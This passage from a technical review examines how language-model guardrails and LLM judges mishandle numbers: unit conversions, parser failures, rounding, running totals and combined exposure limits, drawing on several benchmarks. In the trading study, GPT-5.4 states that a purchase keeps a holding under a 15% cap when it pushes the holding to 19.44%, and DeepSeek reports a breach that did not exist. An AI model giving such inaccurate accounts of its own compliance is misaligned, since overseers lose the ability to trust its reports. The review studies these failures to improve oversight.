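| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5 | 93.5 | 99.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

Some drop from the first column to the second is inevitable, because a problem with more versions gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The average problem had about 2.4 versions. If the 9-billion-weight Qwen model were 99.5% accurate on each version independently, it would get about 99% of problems right in every form. It got about 94%, so the form of the numbers clearly mattered. The models were wrong in the same way on every version for at most 0.3% of problems.

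The Qwen models were nearly perfect on converted units, which seems to contradict the trouble older Qwen models had with 110 cm and 1.2 m. The most likely explanation is that the newer models wrote out some working. Although Atta-Duncan had turned off their reasoning mode, they typically used 170 to 200 tokens to answer a unit problem. Mistral Small 4, a much larger model (119 billion weights), typically used 11, barely enough to state the result. Answer length can't fully explain the difference, because Mistral wrote about 110 tokens on a typical fraction problem and still got one in eight wrong. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

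### Errors by powers of ten

Mistral made 301 errors on the 1,000 problems with converted units, and 265 of its answers were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 cm each, and the question asks for the total length in metres. Mistral correctly worked out 3,630 cm and then answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

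Atta-Duncan suggests that the model carried the number for the smaller unit over into the larger one, as in the carpenter's problem. This can't explain the 96 cases that were off by a factor of 10, because the benchmark's conversions are between litres and millilitres, kilometres and metres, and metres and centimetres, where keeping the old number always gives an error of a factor of 100 or 1,000. In those 96 cases, the model more likely converted the number but moved the decimal point by the wrong number of places.

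Accuracy also varied widely between types of problem. Mistral correctly solved 98% of the problems that added two volumes, but only 44% of those that multiplied a length by a number of pieces. An operator who tested it only on volumes would have missed this weakness.

A wide margin normally protects against mistakes, but not against one of this size. The rough rule of two pounds to the kilogram misjudges only boxes within about 10% of the limit, while a value 100 times too high or too low can give the wrong verdict on almost anything. Whether the error causes a miss or a false alarm depends on the rule. If a cable may be at most 50 m long, reading 36.3 m as 3,630 m causes a false alarm. If a robot must stay at least 50 m from a person, the same misreading causes the check to miss that the robot is too close. Atta-Duncan counts errors in both directions together, so his figures don't show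 which is more common.

Checking the format of the answer would not help, because "3630 meters" has a valid number and a valid unit.

### When the software misreads the answer

Initial scores on the scientific notation problems were low mainly because of the parser, the code that extracts the number from the model's answer. Mistral scored 0.5%, GPT-OSS-20B 1.7% and the Qwen models between 14.5% and 34.7%. The parser accepted 14940 and 1.494e4, but not 1.494 × 10⁴, which is how people usually write scientific notation. The prompt required a number and a unit but didn't specify which notations were allowed.

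Atta-Duncan then used a program to rewrite the rejected answers in notation the parser could read, without changing any values. Mistral's score rose to 99.6%, GPT-OSS-20B's to 98.8% and the Qwen models' to between 88.6% and 98.5%. Most of the remaining errors from the two 9-billion-weight Qwen systems were answers cut off by the length limit.

Anyone who reads only the first set of scores would conclude that these models can't add large volumes. The same mismatch can occur in a guardrail, where a program reads a figure from a model and compares it with the limit. If the program blocks the action because it can't read the figure, the result is a false alarm. A more lenient parser that took the first number it found could do more harm, because it would read 1.494 × 10⁴ litres as 1.494 litres and pass it under almost any limit.

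### Voting across notations

The models were rarely wrong in the same way on every version of a question, so one possible check is to ask the question in several notations and distrust the answer if the replies differ. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 problems, with three calls per problem. He compared it with asking the original question three times and with asking it in three wordings that kept the numbers unchanged.

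Changing the notation was no better than changing the wording. Over 1,200 trials with each method, the three replies disagreed 122 times across notations and 15 times across wordings. The majority answer was right in 121 of the 122 disagreements across notations, so sending all 122 to a person would have caught one error and raised 121 false alarms. None of the 15 disagreements across wordings exposed an error. Whenever all three replies agreed, they were correct.

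The test had little power to separate the methods because the majority was rarely wrong on these problems. It also left out scientific notation. A more basic difficulty with using this method for units is that the software must convert exactly between 330 cm and 3.3 m to ask about both. Software that can do this could make the conversion for the check without asking the model.

### The wrong ratio and the wrong product

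A pound is defined exactly in kilograms, but the ratios doctors use to convert between drugs are estimates. To add up a patient's opioids, doctors express each one as the dose of morphine that relieves pain equally well. The systematic review *Opioid equipotency conversions for hospitalized infants* found that some studies equate 1 mg of intravenous morphine with 0.05 mg of intravenous fentanyl, while another relies on a source that gives 0.01 to 0.02 mg. The same fentanyl dose can therefore count as up to five times as much morphine in one study as in another.

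Clinicians have the same problem. In *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, a hospital pharmacist describes asking three doctors to convert the dose of the same patch to oral morphine and getting three different answers. Others in the study took their conversion tables from textbooks, phone apps or memory.

In a conversion like this, a model can choose the wrong ratio or multiply incorrectly. A calculator corrects the multiplication but not the ratio. Writing the approved ratio into the rule addresses that mistake. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which examines models' medical calculations step by step, makes a similar distinction. It counts a unit error when, for instance, a model puts a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L into a formula that requires mg/dL, and it grades the arithmetic that follows separately.

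Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) estimated how much each kind of mistake matters in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*. MedCalc-Bench is a set of patient notes with questions that require one of 55 medical formulas or scoring systems, some of them drug conversions. Models normally have to recall the formula. When Krohn-Grimberghe put it in the prompt, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% for the mid-sized Chinese model GLM-4.6V, and from 36.0% to 85.5% for its successor GLM-4.7, which was tested on a quarter of the questions. Detailed instructions for working through the problem added almost no accuracy.

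By this estimate, failure to recall the formula accounted for a loss of about 30 percentage points, imprecise arithmetic for 5 to 13, and misreading the patient's note for 3 to 5. The split is rough. Both GLM models could run Python code, so their arithmetic might have been worse without it, but nobody recorded how often they used it. The benchmark also covers much more than conversions. Still, supplying the formula helped more than anything else and is also the easiest change to make.

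Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 defects in the benchmark's own code, including conversion errors. One formula multiplied by a conversion factor where it should have divided, and another had two digits swapped in a molecular weight. The most serious error for a dose check was in the factor for fentanyl patches, which was 0.13 instead of the 2.4 given by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. With the right factor, a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour counts as 60 mg of morphine a day. With the wrong one, it counts as 3.25 mg and would pass a check with a 50 mg ceiling. This human-written code was published as an answer key, so it would have marked a model's correct answer as wrong.

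### Rounding before the check begins

A check that uses the right ratio and exact arithmetic can still go wrong if one of its inputs was already rounded. Suppose a hoist may lift at most 1,000 lb, and a supplier ships a crate that weighs exactly 1,000 lb. That is 453.59 kg, which the supplier's database stores as 454 kg. The check converts this back to 1,000.9 lb and blocks the crate, even though it is within the limit.

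Rounding the limit has the opposite effect. If someone enters the hoist's 1,000 lb limit as 454 kg, a crate of 453.9 kg passes although it weighs 1,000.7 lb. If the database rounds both the limit and the weights to whole kilograms, crates of almost 1,002 lb pass. These errors are tiny, and a sound hoist would not fail at 1,002 lb. But people often load right up to a limit on purpose, so loads near the limit may be more common than chance would suggest, and some limits are legal ones that allow no excess.

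The established convention is to round a converted maximum or minimum in the direction that doesn't violate the original limit, as Butcher, Crown and Gentry (2006) explain in *The International System of Units (SI)*, a guide published by NIST. Their example is a safety code that requires 10 feet of clearance from electrical lines. Ten feet is 3.048 m, and for most purposes 3 m would do, but the converted rule must require 3.05 m. By the same logic, the hoist's limit should become 453 kg. They also advise rounding only once, as the last step.

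Software that doesn't use a language model also makes conversion errors. *The Safer Prescription of Opioids Tool (SPOT)* reports a trial of an opioid conversion app for palliative care. The app's results matched the Scottish guidelines in 258 of 268 calculations. All ten mismatches involved fentanyl patches, which come in fixed strengths. When a result fell exactly on the border between two strengths, the app rounded up to the stronger patch, but the guidelines call for the weaker one. The developers corrected this error.

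Rounding in a conversion ratio can also cause errors that are hard to notice. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) gives an example that converts 162.935 mg of oral hydrocortisone to dexamethasone, where the benchmark's answer is 6.029 mg. Standard tables equate 20 mg of hydrocortisone with 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a ratio of 0.0375, which gives 6.11 mg. The benchmark's answer is consistent with a ratio rounded to 0.037. This difference of about 1% is enough to change a verdict if the limit lies between the two results. In that case, a language model that converted correctly from the standard table would disagree with the checker, and its operator would have to check the ratio to four decimal places to find the cause.

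### Tests of leading models

Most of these studies used small models or turned reasoning off, often both, so they provide little evidence about leading models. Ni's tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 include conversions between notations, such as from 3/4 to a decimal, but none between units.

The closest test of leading models is *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), which gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to school maths problems and asked them to finish. One version switched the unit partway through without changing the amount. For example, in a problem that asks how many hours someone jogs, the partial solution gave the total as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. Each model saw 100 such problems, and the table shows how many it got right with the ordinary steps and with the switched unit.

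| Model | Ordinary steps | Unit switched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 77 |
| Ministral 3B | 83 | 50 |

Only the drops for GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 3B were statistically significant. GPT-5.2's eight-point drop may also overstate its difficulty with units, because many of the questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit. A model that kept working in seconds and gave the correct number of seconds would be marked wrong. Answering in seconds would still be a fault in a guardrail if the next program expected minutes. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake on a problem that asked for minutes, answering 9,600 seconds.

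The task also differs from a safety check because the models were given a unit that someone else had changed, whereas a guard has to notice that two quantities have different units. None of these results shows how often a leading model with its reasoning on would pass a 9.5 kg box under a 20 lb limit. The rate is probably very low when both units are in plain view.

Only one result on medical conversions comes from a model using its full reasoning. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had failed even with the formula and instructions in the prompt. GPT-5.2 could search the web and use tools, and it solved 140 of them. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 29 of the 58 failures to the model and 19 to faults in the benchmark, including four where the patient's note and the answer key used conflicting units. The remaining ten were too ambiguous to judge.

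## Running totals, projections and combined limits

A guard can read and convert a value correctly and still pass a violation, because many limits apply to a sum. The guard then has to collect several numbers before it can check the limit. Three kinds of rule require this. A running total adds the proposed action to earlier ones. A projection calculates what a quantity will be after the action. A combined limit applies to the sum of several different quantities, each with its own limit.

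### Running totals

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe an AI agent that buys office supplies for a company. It needs approval for any purchase above $100, and it may spend at most $250 a day. One day it makes three purchases of $90 each. Every purchase is under $100, but the total is

90 + 90 + 90 = 270,

which is $20 over the daily cap. The third purchase breaks the rule although it is identical to the other two. To catch it, a check has to know about the $180 that the agent has already spent.

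Kurady and colleagues call this a cumulative sum violation. Each component works correctly, but the violation gets through because none of them tracks the total. A more accurate model would not help, since a check that sees only a $90 purchase and a $100 limit compares them correctly all three times. They argue from worked examples and do not measure how often such violations happen. They also mention an older parallel in finance, where the rules against structuring apply to a series of related transactions and not to each one alone.

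Adding up the purchases is easy, but someone first has to decide which ones count. A cancelled order might or might not count, and "daily" could mean the calendar day or the last 24 hours. The software also has to assign each purchase to the right buyer. If one buyer appears under several accounts or aliases, as Kurady and colleagues point out, the total will be wrong even if the record is complete.

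A running total can also clear something that looks like a violation. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits workers' exposure to many airborne substances by the average over an eight-hour shift. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016), which contains these rules, gives an example with a limit of 100 parts per million (ppm). A worker breathes air with 150 ppm for two hours, 75 ppm for two hours and 50 ppm for four:

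(2 × 150 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8 = 81.25 ppm.

The exposure is acceptable, so a check that compared the highest reading with 100 ppm would raise a false alarm. During the shift, a guard could treat the limit as a total of 800 ppm-hours. After four hours the worker has accumulated 450 ppm-hours, which leaves 350, or an average of 87.5 ppm over the remaining four hours.

### Projections

Suppose an investment account may hold at most 15% of its value in any one asset. The account is worth $10,000, it holds $1,200 of one cryptocurrency, and an agent wants to buy another $500 of it. After the trade the share would be

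(1,200 + 500) ÷ 10,000 = 17%.

The existing holding is 12% of the account and the order is 5%, so neither exceeds the cap alone. Apart from fees, the account's value stays at $10,000 because the purchase only turns cash into cryptocurrency.

Prices complicate the projection. If an asset makes up a share w of the account and its price rises by a fraction g while everything else stays the same, its new share is

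w(1 + g) ÷ (1 + wg).

A holding of exactly 15% exceeds the 15% cap as soon as its price rises. A holding of 14% reaches the cap after a rise of about 8.4%. To stay within the cap, an agent therefore has to buy less than the cap allows. A check that runs only when the agent trades will not detect a holding that drifts over the cap between trades.

### Combined limits

OSHA also limits mixtures of substances. For these, the Code of Federal Regulations tells employers to compute an additive index:

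Eₘ = C₁ ÷ L₁ + C₂ ÷ L₂ + … + Cₙ ÷ Lₙ.

Each C is the concentration of one substance and each L is that substance's limit. The index, Eₘ, must not exceed 1. If each concentration is in the same unit as its limit, the units cancel, so the same sum can include one substance measured in ppm and another measured in micrograms per cubic metre.

The worked example in the Code of Federal Regulations has three substances at 500, 45 and 40 ppm, with limits of 1,000, 200 and 200 ppm:

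500 ÷ 1,000 + 45 ÷ 200 + 40 ÷ 200 = 0.500 + 0.225 + 0.200 = 0.925.

This mixture is within the limit. If the last concentration were 60 ppm instead of 40, the index would be 1.025 and the mixture would exceed the limit, although no substance would be above half of its own limit. Four substances, each at 26% of its own limit, would also exceed the combined limit. The size of a margin predicts well whether a model compares two numbers correctly, but the combined exposure can be too high even when every individual margin is wide.

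The formula assumes that the effects of the substances add up, which is not always true. After a 1979 inspection, OSHA cited the manufacturer Senco for exposing workers to a mixture of methyl ethyl ketone, xylene and acetone. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which rules on such disputes, held in *Senco Products, Inc* (1982) that the formula may not be valid for substances whose effects are not additive. It sent the case back because nothing in the record showed whether the effects of these three were additive. The professional guideline behind the formula treats effects as additive unless there is good reason to think otherwise, for example because the substances harm different organs. A rule published by the Washington State Legislature applies the formula only to substances "with additive health effects", which leaves the employer to find out which ones those are.

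The commission also disagreed about whether a reader could have known that exposures to different substances had to be added together. An earlier version of the standard prohibited exposure to "any" substance above its listed limit, and the formula for mixtures was in the appendix of a separate pamphlet. The majority thought that the standard included the appendix. The commission's chairman, Rowland, dissented, arguing in part that a reasonable employer would have read the text as a set of limits on individual substances. A language model that reads a similar rule must also determine whether to add amounts together, and it may have only the rule's main text.

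Combined limits also occur outside chemistry. Kurady and colleagues mention a loan application in which the income check, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio are each acceptable, but the credit-risk score calculated from them is high enough to require a referral. If no component computes the score, nobody refers the application.

### A benchmark of sensor readings

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) tested whether models notice combined exposure. The benchmark has 60 invented scenarios from indoor monitoring. In 20 of them, one sensor is over its limit. In another 20, several sensors are high, typically at 70–95% of their limits, but none is over. In the last 20, the model has to identify a type of hazard, such as a carbon monoxide leak without a fire.

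Each prompt listed every sensor's reading, its limit and the standard that the limit supposedly came from, either as a table or in prose. Iqbal ran each version three times on five models, which makes 60 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 1,800 calls. The models had to answer three questions:

- Does each reading exceed its limit?
- Is precautionary action needed?
- What should people do?

A program scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table compares scenarios where one sensor is over its limit ("single") with scenarios where several are high ("combined").

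| Model | Comparison, single | Comparison, combined | Precaution, single | Precaution, combined | Action, single | Action, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.283 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.769 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0.217 | 0.208 | 0.764 | 0.592 |
| Kimi | 1.000 | 0.292 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.131 | 0.000 |
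| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.975 | 0.242 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.017 |

The models caught almost every violation of a single limit, scoring 0.975 to 1.000. The violations ranged from 1% over the limit (70.7 ppm of carbon monoxide against a limit of 70 ppm) to 400% over (350 ppm). The models rarely missed even the 1% violations, which fits the earlier finding that models compare numbers reliably when both are in the same unit and notation.

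On combined exposure, the scores for recognizing that precaution was needed were only 0.000 to 0.208. One scenario had carbon monoxide at 56 ppm, carbon dioxide at 1,640 ppm, fine particles at 44 µg/m³ and volatile organic compounds at 810 parts per billion. With the limits in the prompt, the index is

56 ÷ 70 + 1,640 ÷ 2,000 + 44 ÷ 55 + 810 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23,

more than three times the maximum. According to Iqbal, the models typically listed each sensor as within its safe range and concluded that the room was safe.

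### How far to trust the benchmark

The paper's main result is a contrast between scores on two different questions. The models scored 0.975–1.000 when comparing readings with limits, but 0.000–0.208 when judging whether precaution was needed. On the precaution question, they also scored badly when a single sensor was plainly over its limit, from 0.017 to 0.242. DeepSeek's scores were almost the same in both kinds of scenario.

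The scoring program probably missed many correct answers to this question. When one sensor was over its limit, Gemini scored 0.017 for recognizing that action was needed, yet it recommended 77% of the required actions, which it could hardly have done without recognizing the need. Iqbal says that these scores are lower bounds, because the program gave full credit only if it found the verdict and the reason for it together. This rule doesn't fully explain so low a score, since a correct verdict without a reason should still have earned half a point.

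The statistics on this question are also doubtful. Iqbal reports that the difference between single and combined scenarios was significant at p < 0.001 for every model. But Gemini's two scores correspond to about two points and one point, each out of 120 answers, and that difference is too small for any such test to reach p < 0.001.

The comparison scores also seem inconsistent with Iqbal's description of the answers. In the combined scenarios every reading is below its limit, so a model that says so is right. Iqbal reports that the models did say so, but they scored only 0.000 to 0.292 on this question. A possible reason appears in an appendix, which reports that Gemini usually repeated the question before answering. The program counted the question's words "exceeds its safety threshold" as an answer and gave Gemini a perfect 1.000. Once Iqbal removed the repeated question, the score fell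 to 0.000. Most likely, the program rewarded statements that a reading exceeded its limit, even in scenarios where none did. If so, Gemini's 0.000 may mean that it was right every time. However, Iqbal checked 30 of the combined answers by hand and found that they all matched the program's scores. This is hard to reconcile with that explanation, but also with Iqbal's own description of the answers.

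The recommended actions are better evidence. All five models scored lower on them in the combined scenarios, and Gemini's score fell from 0.769 to 0.167. DeepSeek still recommended more than half of the expected actions, so it can't have treated all of these rooms as safe.

Several of the limits are wrong too. Iqbal gives 70 ppm of carbon monoxide as the level that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) considers immediately dangerous to life or health, but the figure in NIOSH's *Immediately Dangerous To Life or Health (IDLH) Values* is 1,200 ppm. For average exposure over a working day, NIOSH (2005) lists its own recommended limit of 35 ppm and OSHA's legal limit of 50 ppm. The 56 ppm in the example would exceed both if it lasted a full shift. Iqbal's figure may come from home alarms, which, according to UL Standards & Engagement, sound when carbon monoxide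 stays above 70 ppm for an hour.

For carbon dioxide, Iqbal attributes the limit of 2,000 ppm to a standard from ASHRAE, an engineering society for heating and ventilation. ASHRAE's *Technical FAQ* says that its standards contain no carbon dioxide limit, and NIOSH's *Carbon dioxide* (1994) gives 5,000 ppm as the average for a working day. With the legal limits for both gases, the first two terms of the example become

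56 ÷ 50 + 1,640 ÷ 5,000 = 1.12 + 0.33 = 1.45.

Carbon monoxide alone then exceeds its limit. These errors matter less for the models' scores, because the prompts stated the limits the models were supposed to use. But a model that used the legal limit and warned about carbon monoxide would have earned credit for detecting combined exposure without adding any exposures together.

It is also unclear whether these four quantities should be added together. Carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen, while fine particles irritate and damage the lungs. Iqbal notes that the index is meant for substances with similar effects, but applies it to this mixture anyway. Other scenarios include noise, heat or vibration, which the index doesn't cover, so their expected answers depend on general professional practice. Opening a window when four readings are at 80% of their limits is still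 sensible, but the OSHA formula doesn't clearly require it. Iqbal recommends that a certified industrial hygienist review the expected answers.

No prompt asked for the index or said that the readings should count together, and answers were limited to 600 tokens. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were already old when Iqbal published the results in May 2026. The benchmark gives operators good reason to test a guard on combined limits, but its percentages cannot be used as failure rates.

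### Trading under a position cap

A study of trading agents provides stronger evidence, because the agents had the rules in writing, and ordinary code audited their actions. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading models simulated accounts of $10,000 and let them trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares at real market prices from April 13 to May 13, 2026. Every four hours, each agent began a new round in which it could look up prices and news, run Python code and place orders. Its holdings carried over between rounds.

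In one version of the experiment, the agents had to obey hard rules. No asset could make up more than 15% of the account, cash had to be at least 10%, no single order could exceed 20%, and total leverage could not exceed five times the account's value. Before trading, an agent had to list every rule it had checked and whether each passed. A round passed only if the auditing code found no breach of any hard rule.

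Zhao and colleagues also used an LLM judge to score how well the agents identified and explained the rules. The table shows this score next to the pass rate and the final return.

| Model | Rounds passing all hard rules | Score for explaining the rules | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 0.882 | +3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | 0.623 | +5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.4% | 0.775 | +3.1% |
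| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 0.677 | +5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | 0.511 | +4.4% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek earned almost the same return, so an investor looking only at profits would not have noticed that GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as many rounds. Most failures came from breaking the 15% cap. GPT-5.4 broke it 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times, which is close to their total rates of failed rounds.

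These rates include failures that did not involve an arithmetic error. A round could fail because a price rise had pushed a holding over the cap before the agent did anything. On May 1, for example, DeepSeek started a round with 9.92% in cash and 15.06% in the cryptocurrency ether (ETH). It detected both breaches and fixed them with one $60 sale, which brought cash to 10.51% and ETH to 14.47%, but the code still counted the round as a failure.

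The instructions also encouraged agents to keep holdings close to the cap. They described profit as the agent's "primary mission", and under a lower-priority rule, ETH and another cryptocurrency, Solana (SOL), were to make up 30–70% of all holdings. If cash is 10% of the account and does not count as a holding, the two must total at least 27% of the account, an average of 13.5% each, which is just below the cap. Another preference discouraged trades smaller than 10% of the account, but a purchase of that size breaks the cap unless the existing holding is at most 5%. An agent could comply because the hard rules took priority over these preferences, but it had to do the sum each time and had little room for error.

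### GPT-5.4's missing sum

On May 5, GPT-5.4 held about 13.66% of its account in SOL and proposed buying $600 more. It wrote that the purchase "keeps SOL below the 15% cap", but the code recorded a share of 19.44% after the trade.

The paper does not give the value of the account, but the two percentages imply it. The share rose by 5.78 percentage points, so $600 was 5.78% of the account, which must have been worth about $10,380. The existing holding was therefore about $1,418, and the correct projection was

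(1,418 + 600) ÷ 10,380 = 19.4%.

The cap allowed a holding of $1,557, so GPT-5.4 could have bought another $139, but its order was more than four times that amount. Its statement would have been true only if the account had been worth about $45,000.

A rough estimate would have shown that the order exceeded the cap, since $600 is about 6% of a $10,000 account and 14% plus 6% is more than 15%. GPT-5.4 also had Python available. The sentence mentions the existing holding, the order and the cap, so the model had evidently identified the relevant quantities. It may have compared 13.66% with 15% and treated the order as too small to matter, or written the conclusion without calculating anything.

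Two hours later GPT-5.4 placed another order for SOL, for $900, which raised its share to 28.04%. SOL was already at about 19% before the order, so comparing the current holding with the cap would have been enough to rule out any purchase, without a projection.

Qwen3-Max made a related mistake on the first day. It put exactly $1,500, or 15% of its account, into ETH. The price then rose by 5.36%, and the formula for price changes gives a new share of

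0.15 × 1.0536 ÷ (1 + 0.15 × 0.0536) = 15.7%,

which agrees with the recorded 15.69%. Qwen3-Max correctly explained what had happened and sold enough to return to exactly 15%, where the next small rise would break the cap again. In the same round it requested a 15% position in SOL and then a second SOL order of $1,512, which is again about 15% of the account. The code added the $1,284 of SOL that it counted as already held and recorded a projected share of 27.74%. The second order never appeared in the trading ledger, so this breach was an attempt and not a completed trade.

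### An invented breach

DeepSeek made the opposite error on April 19, when it raised a false alarm about holdings that the rules allowed. It reported ETH at 15.10% of its account and SOL at 15.43%, both over the cap. To correct this, it sold $61.88 of ETH and $96.76 of SOL and put $169 into bitcoin. The code detected no breach of any hard rule in that round.

The harm was slight. Under the rules, fees and other trading costs were about 0.15% per trade, so the repair cost roughly 50 cents. GPT-5.4's oversight left the account with almost twice the permitted exposure to one volatile asset.

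DeepSeek's written check cited the right rules, ranked them correctly and worked out how much to sell. Its only error was in the starting percentages. The paper calls these hallucinated but does not print the true shares. The supposed breaches were only 0.10 and 0.43 percentage points over the cap, so an out-of-date price might also have produced them.

Whether an agent writes out a good check is therefore weak evidence of whether it complied. On May 2, DeepSeek worked through 30 steps and several trades without mentioning a rule, and the code found nothing wrong. An operator reading the logs would have found the round with the invented breach more reassuring than this one. DeepSeek cited no rules in 14 of its 163 rounds.

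### Failing to see the sum and failing to do it

The fix depends on which part of the check failed. The office-supplies check never receives the earlier purchases, so telling it to add more carefully would not help. It needs access to the spending record, and one way to provide this is a gate that keeps the running total in ordinary code.

Iqbal's models were given every reading and every limit. In the worked example, each fraction is about 0.8 and the index is above 3, so even a careless calculation would have given a result over 1. Models that called the room safe almost certainly never tried to add the fractions. They could probably have done so if prompted, although a well-informed model might have objected that the formula does not fit the mixture.

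GPT-5.4 failed at a later point. It took into account that the order would add to the existing holding, but its conclusion was inconsistent with the sum. Qwen3-Max's second SOL order is harder to classify. The model had just explained in detail how a holding can exceed the cap, but it sized the order as if it held no SOL. DeepSeek identified the need for a check and calculated a sensible correction, but it used the wrong holdings.

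All of this relies on what the models wrote, which may not match what they computed. A more direct test would give a model the same case in three versions. The first would contain only the readings and their separate limits, the second would add a sentence saying that the quantities count together, and the third would also include the formula with the numbers filled in. Errors that disappear in the second version come from not recognizing that a sum is needed, and errors that remain in the third come from the arithmetic.

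Neither study ran such a comparison. Iqbal used only the plainest version, and Zhao and colleagues gave the agents written rules but no completed formula. The closest test is Krohn-Grimberghe's medical one, where accuracy rose sharply once the prompt contained the formula. Models may therefore often fail before the arithmetic, at least when they have to recall the formula.

For the trading cap, the most explicit version of the question is whether (1,418 + 600) ÷ 10,380 is more than 15%. GPT-5.4 would very probably get that right. If so, its mistake on May 5 was not setting up the calculation, and the Python tool it already had could not help until it did.

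## What share of guardrail errors is numerical

GPT-5.4 broke its trading cap because it did not work out a sum. Measuring how common such mistakes are requires collecting a guardrail's wrong verdicts and sorting them by cause. Few researchers have done this, and their results differ widely. At least a third of one LLM judge's proven errors involved a number, but two larger audits list no numerical cause.

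### A judge checked against the record

Yu and colleagues wrote a symbolic checker to measure how often customer-service agents break their written policies. It goes through recorded conversations and marks each tool call that breaks a rule. It had 16 rules for an airline and, at first, nine for a shop. They tested its reliability by comparing it with an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. They selected 160 tool calls that changed a record, for example by cancelling a booking. Each business supplied 80 calls, of which the checker had marked 30 as violations and 50 as permitted.
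2. The judge read the whole conversation up to each call, along with the policy clauses that the checker covers. It did not see the checker's rules or verdicts.
3. Where the two disagreed about a fact, such as the booking time or a passenger's baggage allowance, the researchers worked it out again mechanically from the recorded data.

The judge gave a verdict on 159 calls and agreed with the checker on 82 of them, or 51.6%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.02. When the judge received the full policy instead of the selected clauses, agreement was 50.0%. The 77 disagreements had these causes:

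| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The judge was wrong about a fact that the record settles | 30 |
| Whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes | 24 |
| Whether the agent must list the details before the customer says yes | 19 |
| The checker missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

More than half of the disagreements were therefore about how to read the rule on confirmation, and neither side was clearly wrong. The checker missed three errors, a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for the same item, and none of them involved numbers.

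The paper describes 17 of the judge's 30 errors and leaves the other 13 to its accompanying data.

| What the judge did | Errors | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a change of cabin because some flights might already have been flown, although all were in the future | 7 | false alarm |
| Passed a baggage charge that the agent had calculated wrongly | 6 | miss |
| Ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier was outside the 24-hour cancellation window | 4 | false alarm |

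That makes 6 misses and 11 false alarms. The cancellation errors are the most clearly numerical, because the judge had to subtract one time from another and compare the result with 24 hours. At 23 hours, or 0.96 of the limit, these bookings were about as close to their limit as the 9.5 kg box is to the gripper's, but on the permitted side. The judge may have treated a booking made the previous day as more than 24 hours old, although the paper doesn't print its reasoning.

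The baggage errors are harder to classify. The agent made the arithmetic errors, and the judge should have caught them. According to Yu and colleagues, the judge passed all six charges for reasons involving the customer's confirmation, which are irrelevant to the baggage rule. It probably never checked the amounts. Iqbal's models similarly seem to have called rooms safe without adding up the exposures.

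If only the cancellation errors count as numerical, they make up 4 of the 30 proven errors, or 13%. Including the baggage charges raises this to 10 of 30, or 33%. Both figures are minimums, because the 13 errors that the paper doesn't describe may also involve numbers. If all of them did, the share including baggage charges would be 77%. The cabin errors are probably not numerical. Recognizing that a flight is in the future requires comparing two dates, but the judge called the flights "unverified", which suggests that it did not try to compare the dates.

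The misses matter more to an operator than the overall share. All six misses the paper describes involved a charge that someone had to calculate.

This is still thin evidence. The sample was not random, because it included every violation the checker had found in runs protected by a gate. The three such violations in the airline runs were all wrong baggage charges, so the sample probably contains more baggage errors than ordinary traffic would. Because the benchmark runs each airline task five times, the four cancellation errors could all concern the same booking. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 160 calls depended on a number, so readers can't calculate an error rate for numerical checks from these counts.

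### A guard that misread clicks and scrolling

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained PolicyGuard-4B, a small guard with 4 billion weights. It is unrelated to the PolicyGuard system that produced the faulty baggage checklist. PolicyGuard-4B reads one rule and a list of a web agent's actions, and outputs whether the actions break the rule.

In the paper's opening example, a shopping agent buys alcohol against instructions, adds more than one cake and spends over $200 in total. Detecting the last two violations requires a count and a sum, but most of the benchmark's rules don't seem to involve numbers. GPT-4o drafted two or three rules for each of 733 recorded browsing sessions, with one constraint per rule, and the paper's examples are about clicking links, filling in forms and confirming deletions. The sessions are lists of steps, such as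 clicking "My Account" or scrolling down, and a guard can't add up prices if the list leaves them out.

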